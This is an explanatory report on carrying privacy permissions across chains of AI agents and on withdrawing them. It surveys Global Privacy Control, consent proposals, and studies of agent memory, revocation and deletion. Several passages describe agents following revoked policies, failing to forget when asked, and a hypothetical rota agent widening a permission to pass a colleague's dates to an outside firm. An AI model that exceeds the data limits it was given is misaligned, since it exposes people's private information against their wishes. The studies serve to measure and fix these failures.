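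### Privacy signals on the web

Developers have tried before to attach privacy choices to ordinary traffic. Kochar and colleagues describe three attempts on the web:

- The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a W3C standard from 2002, let websites publish their data practices in a form that software could read and act on. It had no enforcement behind it, and few sites adopted it.
- Do Not Track was a short signal that browsers sent with each request. It depended on companies regulating themselves, and it failed for the same reason.
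- Global Privacy Control (GPC) is also a short signal, which opts the user out of the sale and sharing of their data. California requires businesses to honour it and will require every browser to offer it from 2027. Attorneys general in three states have brought enforcement actions, and compliance is improving slowly.

Do Not Track and GPC are technically similar, so the law probably accounts for much of the difference. A new metadata field may therefore not be enough on its own. The US notice on addiction-treatment records is a useful comparison because it is very short, but recipients must legally obey it.

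A signal also has to do more between agents than it did on the web. A browser contacts each site directly and can attach the user's choice to every request. An agent may pass data to a second agent, which passes it to a third that the user has never heard of, and the choice has to stay with the data at each step. GPC also expresses one person's choice about their own data. If Sam's assistant sent it with Priya's dates, the recipient would naturally take it as Sam's preference. GPC can't express limits such as "the planner only" or "until 28 March" either.

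### Settings in current products

Kochar and colleagues also audited the privacy controls of 30 AI products from 18 of the companies. In October 2026 they collected the products' policies, help pages and developer documentation, and listed every control that let a user, administrator or developer stop or limit something. The denominators vary because some controls don't apply to every product.

| Control | Products that offer it |
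|---|---|
| Choose which connected services and third parties receive data | 18 of 30 |
| Opt out of model training | 18 of 29 |
| Opt out of sale or sharing for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Opt out of analytics and product improvement | 7 of 29 |
| Opt out of human review | 6 of 30 |

Only 40% of the settings had a documented default, so users often can't tell what happens if they do nothing. Some controls are also weaker than their names suggest. Claude's incognito chats stay on the company's systems for 30 days, and Gemini's temporary chats stay for 72 hours. The audit covers what companies document and did not test whether the controls work.

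Only the people who use or run the product have controls, so Priya has none. The researchers' list of controls that people ought to have is also about users. One item would stop data from travelling further along a chain of agents than the task requires, unless the user, in this case Sam, allows it.

### A preference on every message

Kochar and colleagues then built eight prototypes to test whether agents could pass preferences along, using GPC as the example. Neither protocol had a field for the signal, so they put it in the metadata of both.

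In the travel prototype, a user asks for help with a five-day trip to Japan. The main agent sends the request to a search agent over A2A, the search agent calls a web-search tool over MCP, and a third agent writes the itinerary. The main agent attaches the user's preference to every A2A message and every MCP call. The MCP server reads the preference and does not save the trip to the user's profile, log the conversation or look up the user's history. The user gets the same itinerary they would have received without the preference.

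Another prototype shows that some logging can continue despite such a signal. An agent researches the iPhone 17 across eight technology publishers, and its calls pass through software run by the company that provides the language model. With the preference attached, the publishers that honoured it stopped logging the agent's visits. The provider's log barely changed. It still recorded which publishers the agent had contacted, in what order and with what questions, so the provider kept a more complete record than any of the publishers would have had.

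The researchers wrote the software on both sides, so this does not measure how any real provider behaves. But it shows that a preference addressed to the final recipient may not cover the companies that carry the message. If Sam's assistant attached Priya's limits to its message to the rota agent, the planner's software might follow them while the assistant's vendor kept the dates in a log.

The prototypes also show that passing on a preference needn't make an agent less useful, but they don't show what an unwilling recipient would do. Kochar and colleagues note that users can inspect an agent on their own computer but have to trust the company when the agent runs in the cloud. For agents that use MCP, they recommend mandatory checks by interceptors, programs that can inspect, filter or change traffic between an agent and its tools. An interceptor at Priya's employer could check the address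 on an outgoing email against her permission record before the email reached the mail server.

### Whose consent is on record?

GPC answers a single question. Two proposals from 2026 would record much more, but they record different people's agreement.

*Anumati* deals with the terms that a service sets for agents that call it. Its author once built a system that tracked which version of a company's terms each customer had accepted, and the median customer spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. An agent can at least go through every clause. The proposal, which would work as an extension to A2A or MCP, has three parts:

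1. The service publishes a policy document with numbered versions, in which each clause is a permission, a prohibition or an obligation.
2. The calling agent writes a consent record with an entry for every clause, showing whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. If it accepts only some clauses, the service blocks the functions that the disputed clauses govern.
3. Before each action, the agent writes an adherence event that names the relevant clause, gives its decision and explains its reasoning.

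Suppose the outside firm's policy lets it keep booking messages for a year. The rota agent could correctly read the clause, accept it and log the acceptance, even though Priya wanted her dates deleted after 28 March. The record would prove that the employer's agent had agreed to the firm's terms, but it would contain no consent from Priya. The adherence events are also the agent's own account of its behaviour, so they don't prove that it complied.

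The policy document could still help her. If the firm's retention period is machine-readable, the employer can compare it with her permission record before sending anything, and have the rota agent dispute the clause or leave out the dates.

*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026), a paper about robots, starts from the affected person instead. In one scenario, a patient agrees to "daily care" from a nursing robot, which passes medication to a pharmacy robot, which passes it to a robot at the bedside. The last robot has no information about the conversation in which the patient agreed. Haklidir's record of the original consent has six parts: the person, the permitted actions, the places, the period, the exclusions and a flag for delegation. The flag is 0 unless the person sets it to 1, so a robot that receives no instruction about delegation may not pass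 the consent on.

That default would suit Priya well, because Haklidir's flag forbids onward sharing unless it is explicitly allowed, whereas an ordinary A2A message that doesn't mention onward sharing leaves the next agent free to decide. A single flag can't express her whole request, though, because she allowed Sam to tell one person. She would need a list of recipients in place of the list of places, with the flag set to 1 in Sam's record and 0 in the planner's.

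Haklidir also proposes a score for how far a chain has strayed. If S₀ is the set of things the person originally allowed and Cₙ is the set that the nth delegation allows, the score is

1 − |Cₙ ∩ S₀| / |Cₙ|

Suppose Priya allowed both Sam and the planner to use her dates to arrange cover. A later record allows the planner to use them to arrange cover and the outside firm to use them to reschedule a visit. Only one of the later record's two uses is within the original scope, so the score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A proportion can hide a serious breach, since a record that allowed 99 acceptable uses and one announcement to the whole office would score only 0.01. For personal information, rejecting any record that scores above zero would be safer.

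Haklidir argues that robots need special treatment because their actions can be physically irreversible, and would require fresh consent for any such action regardless of the score. Disclosure can't be undone either once people in the office know about Priya's surgery, so it seems reasonable to require fresh consent before an agent sends sensitive information to someone new. The paper illustrates its ideas with worked scenarios but includes no tests on robots or software.

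### Priya's limits in a message

Here is how Sam's assistant might send the dates to the rota agent over A2A. The example leaves out the message identifier and other routine fields. The extension's name is invented, since no standard one exists.

```
{
  "parts": [
    { "text": "Please arrange cover for Priya, away 14 to 28 March." }
  ],
  "metadata": {
    "urn:example:permission-record:v1": {
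      "subject": "priya",
      "source": "priya",
      "information": "absence dates",
      "recipients": ["sam", "rota-planner"],
      "purpose": "arranging-cover",
      "lastDay": "2027-03-28",
      "onwardSharing": false,
      "duties": ["send-record-with-copies", "delete-after-last-day"],
      "evidence": "sam-note-17"
    }
  }
}
```

As before, a recipient's own agents count as part of that recipient, and the record for the reason stays with Sam's assistant.

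The rota agent might ignore the record, possibly by accident, because a program can read a message's text without reading its metadata. A sample A2A server that Ghumare reproduces passes only the text to the agent. The rota agent may then write "Priya is away until 28 March" to the outside firm, and A2A reports no error. The rota agent's reply should list the extensions it used, so Sam's assistant might notice that this one is missing, but only after sending the dates.

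The rota agent might also narrow the record. Suppose the planner has a calendar agent that only needs to know Priya can't make a client visit on 18 March. The rota agent sends only that date, in a record that expires at the end of that day. The calendar agent gets less information for a shorter time, and nobody has to ask Priya.

The rota agent might instead widen the record by adding the outside firm to the recipients and sending the firm all the dates. The message would still be valid under A2A. This is arguably worse than dropping the record, because the booking agent now has what looks like Priya's permission.

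A later agent may narrow a limit but never widen it. For Priya's record, the rule works like this:

| Field | A later agent may | It may not |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Remove a name | Add a name |
| Purpose | Choose a narrower one | Choose a broader or different one |
| Last day | Bring it forward | Push it back |
| Onward sharing | Change yes to no | Change no to yes |
| Duties | Add one | Remove one |

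Software can enforce this by keeping the original record and storing each agent's changes beside it. If R₀ is the set of uses that Priya allowed and R₁ to Rₙ are the sets that later agents allowed, the permitted uses are those in all of them:

R₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

Adding the outside firm to an agent's own set has no effect, because the firm isn't in R₀. Labels in information flow control combine lists of readers in the same way. Keeping the original also limits the damage from a mistaken restriction. If the rota agent wrongly decides that nobody may have the dates, its error affects only the copies it sends, and Sam's assistant can still give the dates to the planner.

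Sam's assistant could sign the original record so that later agents can detect edits. A signature doesn't help if someone removes the whole record, so the employer still has to track which of the rota agent's messages use her dates.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) cites A2A's guidance that agents should treat extension data from outside parties as untrusted. A forged permission can do more harm than a forged restriction, so an agent should check the evidence before it acts on a permission.

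If the firm needs the dates, A2A lets the rota agent pause its task and ask for authorisation, which has to come from Priya through Sam. If she agrees, Sam's assistant issues a second record that names the firm and cites her reply, and the planner's copy keeps its original limits.

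## What happens when permission is withdrawn or expires?

By 29 March, the planner's permission to keep Priya's dates has expired. Suppose that on the same morning Priya tells Sam she would rather his assistant didn't keep the reason for her absence. Agents can prepare for an expiry date because it is in the permission record, but they learn of a withdrawal only when someone tells them.

Suppose too that some of the earlier failures happened, so the assistant saved both facts in one note and the rota agent gave the outside firm her dates. The information is now in at least five places:

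| Place | What it contains | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Sam's message to his assistant | Dates and reason | Priya, in conversation |
| The assistant's memory note | Dates and reason | Sam's message |
| The assistant's summary of March, written from weekly summaries | "Priya off for surgery, back at the end of the month" | The memory note, through a weekly summary |
| The rota agent's store | Dates | The assistant's handoff |
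| The firm's booking log | Dates | The rota agent's message |

If Sam deletes the memory note, the summary of March still mentions the surgery, because it is a separate text. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, describes deletion as a cascade that has to reach logs, summaries, cached prompts, shared memories and the numerical codes that search systems use to compare meanings.

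### Asking an agent to forget

Sam will probably just type "Forget about Priya's surgery". Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested requests like this on six memory systems, using up to three language models with each. They wrote 50 long conversations containing 135 requests to forget something, then questioned the systems about those facts, sometimes with tricks such as role play. To pass, a system had to reveal nothing about the fact it was told to forget, remember three unrelated facts and still learn similar new ones. No combination of memory system and language model passed for more than 1.5% of the requests, and most passed for none.

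That standard is strict, but the separate scores were poor too. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the mem0 system recalled 89.7% of the target facts when nobody had asked it to forget them. After being asked to forget them, it handled only 8.5% of direct questions correctly.

Often the request didn't change the stored facts. The simplest system had no way to delete anything, so it saved the request as one more message. In Sam's case, that would create another note about Priya's surgery. LangMem with GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem and deleted facts that nobody had mentioned, including a user's street address.

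Commercial assistants can fail in similar ways. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes a user who asked Microsoft's Copilot to remove a sensitive fact. The fact disappeared from the list of saved memories, and Copilot said it would not retain it. Copilot then used the fact again because it was still in the chat history.

### Revoked records that agents still follow

When a new fact contradicts an old one, some memory systems keep the old one but mark it as invalid, so that people can later check what the system knew at a given time. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) examines whether agents stop using a fact once it is marked invalid.

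In one study, researchers loaded five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement, then searched each system with an ordinary question. An agent received the text of the results and chose between an action that only the revoked policy allowed and one that followed the current policy. They tested nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

None of the systems enforced revocation in every case, and they failed in three ways:

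- cognee, langmem and mem0 never recorded the revocation when the change arrived as ordinary text.
- Zep recorded some revocations, but applications had no way to see which facts they covered.
- Graphiti showed applications the mark but returned the revoked policy anyway. mem0 did the same after the researchers switched off its default filter.

Graphiti and the unfiltered mem0 returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above its replacement. Agents using them took the forbidden action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The agents saw two conflicting policies with no dates or marks, so even a very capable model had no sound way to tell which was current. Telling the agents to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%. Removing revoked records before the agent read anything reduced the rate to zero.

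mem0's default filter does this for records with an expiry date. It would have hidden Priya's dates on 29 March if somebody had entered the date in the right field. A sentence such as "the planner can keep these until 28 March" would probably not have been enough, since mem0 recorded none of the nine revocations that the researchers stated in prose.

Shen and Toyoda's team also built a guard that checks search results before the agent sees them. It withholds anything marked as revoked, then withholds the older of any two facts that contradict each other. If it can't determine which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version relied on the order of the search results to decide which fact was older. With one store that supplied no dates, it hid the current policy and raised the rate of forbidden actions from 0% to 100%.

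The finished guard prevented every forbidden action when the memory store exposed a mark. When changes arrived as ordinary text, the guard still prevented every forbidden action with mem0, but with Zep it only reduced the number from 364 to 315 of 810 trials. With cognee and Graphiti, agents did slightly worse with the guard than without it, because the guard sometimes wrongly treated unrelated facts as contradictory.

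The revoked items in this study were company policies and one stored instruction, so the 43.1% doesn't predict how often agents would ignore a person who withdraws consent. In the closest scenario, an old rule had let personal data go to outside vendors, and agents allowed the export in 94.4% of trials. The same fault should affect consent, because a store that returns revoked policies would also return revoked permissions.

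Withdrawn consent may be harder to handle than the revoked policies in the study, each of which had a replacement that forbade the action. Priya might simply ask Sam to delete something. A search could then return "the planner may have Priya's dates" and nothing that contradicts it, so the guard would depend entirely on the mark. This is a good reason to keep permissions in a record that software checks before each use, rather than among an agent's memories.

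A filter can also miss conclusions that an agent has saved. In a further test with Graphiti, Shen and colleagues took decisions from agents that had followed a revoked policy and saved them as new records. Later agents repeated the forbidden action in 71.6% to 83.1% of runs, even with revoked records filtered out, because the store treated the saved decisions as current. When Graphiti's own software selected which decisions to keep, it stored only 12.0% of them, and later agents repeated the action in 7.5% to 12.8% of runs.

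The rota agent could cause this problem by writing "Sent the firm Priya's dates, as agreed". After she withdraws her permission, another agent might read that note as approval to send them again. A reviewing agent that reads the same store is also a weak safeguard. In runs with no filter where the first agent chose the forbidden action, the reviewing agent chose it too 96.3% of the time.

### Following the trail of derived copies

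Ohrimenko proposes DeLLM, a system that records which earlier messages the model read before it wrote each new one. To delete a message, DeLLM follows these links forward and removes everything it reaches. Starting from Sam's message, it would find the memory note, then the weekly summary, then the summary of March.

Like a strict label tracker, DeLLM assumes that anything the model read may have influenced what it wrote. If the model read the whole conversation every time, deleting one early message would remove every later reply. DeLLM therefore retrieves at most five relevant earlier messages for each reply.

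In one test of DeLLM, users gave the system ten facts about an invented person and later asked it to delete one. An ordinary assistant with memory still answered 96% to 98.5% of questions about the deleted facts, depending on the model. DeLLM answered 2.5%, close to the 1% to 1.7% for a model with no memory, and it still answered every question about the other facts. Deleting messages by similarity of meaning worked much less well. In a smaller comparison, a search broad enough to match DeLLM's deletion rate left the assistant able to answer only 25.8% of questions about the facts it should have kept.

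The platform has to record the source of information before anyone asks for a deletion, and keep that record separate from any summary. Ding and colleagues point out that a system that discards its sources when it summarises loses the links it would need to follow. Those sources can't be reliably identified from the summary either, since Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* that rewriting a memory can make a web page's claim look like user history.

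DeLLM may also mark messages as unavailable instead of erasing them. That would protect Priya only if every later search excluded marked items, which Graphiti's default search did not do.

### Making derived memories unreadable

Even real deletion can leave text in backups or unused parts of a file. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, gave mem0 six messages containing three secrets, then searched for the secrets and deleted every matching memory. The secrets no longer appeared in any active memory, but all three were still in mem0's files, partly because its history database keeps the text of deleted memories.

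Their system, Linera, encrypts each memory so that destroying one key also makes everything derived from it unreadable. It works like this:

1. Each incoming message gets its own key, which the software calculates from a master secret and the message's tag.
2. When the model writes a summary, the software lists everything the model could see at the time as the summary's parents.
3. It calculates the summary's key from the keys of all its parents, plus a value unique to the summary.
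4. To forget a message, it changes the master secret so that nobody can calculate that message's key again. The keys of unrelated messages still work.

If S is the master secret, t is an item's tag, and F and H are one-way functions, the keys are:

```
message:   k = F(S, t)
summary:   k = H(k₁, k₂, …, kₘ, F(S, t))
```

Here k₁ to kₘ are the parents' keys. If one of them is missing, nobody can calculate the summary's key, or the key of anything written from that summary. The software doesn't need to find the copies, so the method also covers encrypted backups that an organisation can't easily edit.

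Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane planted secrets such as door codes in long conversations and had a language model write memories from the conversations. They then had each system forget the messages that contained the secrets, and gave an attacker all the files and the current keys. They counted a secret as recovered even if the attacker learned only its topic.

| Method | Recovered with a small model (of 35) | Recovered with a larger model (of 71) |
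|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 35 | 70 |
| A separate key for each item or period | 22 | 67 |
| Linera, with only the three most similar items as parents | 3 | 13 |
| Linera, with everything the model saw as parents | 0 | 0 |

Separate keys made the original messages unreadable, but the model had copied many of the secrets into memories that had their own keys. Linera's strictest version prevented this, but with the small model, forgetting a random 1% of messages erased 74.8% of the derived memories.

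This happens because a memory survives only if the user keeps every message it depends on. If a share p of messages disappears at random and a memory depends on f of them, its chance of surviving is about (1 − p)^f. With p at 1%, a memory based on four messages has a 96% chance (0.99⁴), while one based on 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). The summaries in these tests depended on well over 100 messages on average, because the model also read earlier summaries while writing them.

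Writing memories from four messages at a time, without earlier summaries, solved most of the problem. With the larger model, the share of memories lost after forgetting 1% of messages fell from 73.0% to 3.8%. An agent can also rewrite lost memories from the messages that remain. Forgetting 1% of messages cut the larger model's question-answering score from 27.8 to 13.8, and rewriting the lost summaries raised it to 27.9.

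An employer would still have to plan for losing information it needs. If Priya withdrew permission on 20 March for her dates to be used, destroying the key to Sam's message would also make the cover plan unreadable, including the name of the engineer replacing her. The planner would have to enter the replacement's shifts again as new information.

Ameur and colleagues also describe their method's limits. It doesn't remove what a model learned in training, facts repeated in other messages, or copies that left the system before the deletion. It also fails if an attacker obtained the master secret before the change, so an old backup of that secret would defeat it. The method doesn't cover the outside firm's log, because the firm received readable text.

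### When other records still give the fact away

A secret can also survive in records that never mention it, such as Sam's calendar entry for the surgical ward or a message arranging Priya's lift home. Neither record was derived from Sam's message about the surgery, so tracing where that message's information went would not find them.

In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a secret could still be inferred after it was deleted. They placed each of 456 invented secrets in a long conversation, along with about eight ordinary messages that together implied it. They then deleted the messages that stated the secret and everything derived from them. A language model given the remaining relevant records could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets, depending on the memory system and the model. After ten more deletions chosen by a model, 39% to 76% of the secrets were still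 recoverable.

Deleting three well-chosen messages would have been enough on average, but the software often failed to find the right ones. The assistants' own searches also revealed the secrets much less often than the full set of remaining records did, so even if Sam's assistant can't say why Priya was away, its records may still contain the reason.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave every secret a trail of clues, so these figures don't measure how often real secrets leave one. But hospital appointments, travel and rota changes do tend to produce such clues. Sam would have to search for them separately and decide which records he was willing to lose.

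### Storing less in the first place

*Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce what needs deleting later, starting from the observation that an agent may need to read something without needing to keep it. If a user asks "Do I have a meeting reminder?", the agent may have to read a notification that contains a name, a phone number and an office address, but afterwards it needs to keep only "yes" or "no".

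The Purpose IR system has a small language model interpret the user's request. Ordinary software then turns the result into a short program that specifies what the agent may look for, what it may work out from that, and which results may go into memories, summaries and handoffs. The agent can use everything else as evidence, but the software doesn't store it for later steps.

Across 1,200 test cases, Purpose IR kept unauthorised content out of the stored text in 99.6% and preserved what the task needed in 83.3%. It did both in 83.3% of cases, compared with 55.8% for a version of FIDES, the next best high-privacy method. Without the step that stores only approved results, Purpose IR kept unauthorised content out in 34.9% of cases.

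The guarantee depends on interpreting the request correctly. On 300 more complicated requests, the small model led to the intended program in 194 cases and a larger one in 288. Even a correct interpretation may violate Priya's limits, because the system follows the user's purpose. If Sam asked for a list of why each colleague was away, the task would require the reason for Priya's absence. Her limits would have to be added to the program separately.

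DeLLM can remove a fact that nobody considered sensitive until later, but it needs a complete trail and may erase useful work. Purpose IR needs no trail for details it never stored, but it can't supply them if a later task needs them. It also can't remove details the agent had good reason to store. For example, the rota agent needed Priya's dates until 28 March, so somebody still has to delete them on 29 March.

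It makes sense to use the two together. If Sam's assistant had sent and saved only what the cover plan required, no summary of March would include the surgery, and there would be far fewer places to search. Shorter records would also have fewer parents, so each deletion would destroy less.

### What nobody can take back

Stopping future use is the most urgent step and usually the easiest, because software can reject requests as soon as the permission record changes. Finding and deleting copies can come later. The table shows how much the employer can still do for Priya on 29 March.

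| What remains | Can the employer undo it? |
|---|---|
| Future use by its own agents | Yes, if every agent checks the current record |
| Copies in its own systems | Yes, if it knows where they are |
| Summaries and conclusions drawn from them | Mostly, by deleting and rewriting them |
| The dates in the firm's booking log | Only if the firm cooperates |
| Decisions already taken | Sometimes, but deleting the data doesn't do it |
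| What people have learned | No |

The firm may have its own legal grounds for keeping the entry, and a message about a withdrawal can get lost. Early expiry dates help with lost messages, because a cooperative recipient's software will delete its copy on time even if nobody contacts it. The rota agent could have set the firm's copy to expire as soon as the firm had moved the visit.

Deleting data doesn't reverse decisions made with it. Nobody needs to move the client visit back, but suppose a manager had used Priya's dates to mark down her attendance. Erasing the dates would leave the bad mark in place and remove the evidence of the reason for it. Someone would have to redo the assessment without the dates before erasing them. Agents offer little help with this kind of repair. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed by Ding and colleagues included any way to return an agent to an earlier state.

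Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also cause new harm. The survey describes agents that repeat outside actions after a restart, such as sending a payment twice, or regain authority they had already used up. If the employer restored the rota agent from a backup made on 20 March, the agent would have Priya's dates again and might send them to the firm a second time. To prevent this, the employer would need to keep a list of withdrawals outside the backup and apply it before the agent resumes work.

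Keeping such a list conflicts with deletion. Investigators need to know who received the dates, and some logs prevent anyone from altering old entries so that nobody can hide a breach. A log of this kind that included the full text of every message would keep a permanent record of the surgery. An entry such as "record 18 withdrawn on 29 March, two recipients notified" lets an auditor check what was done without revealing the surgery, provided that record 18 has been deleted.

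If the planner has read the summary of March, no software can make them forget what it revealed. Sam can ask them not to repeat the reason, and he should tell Priya what happened. She may want to speak to the planner herself, or tell the rest of the team before they hear it from someone else.
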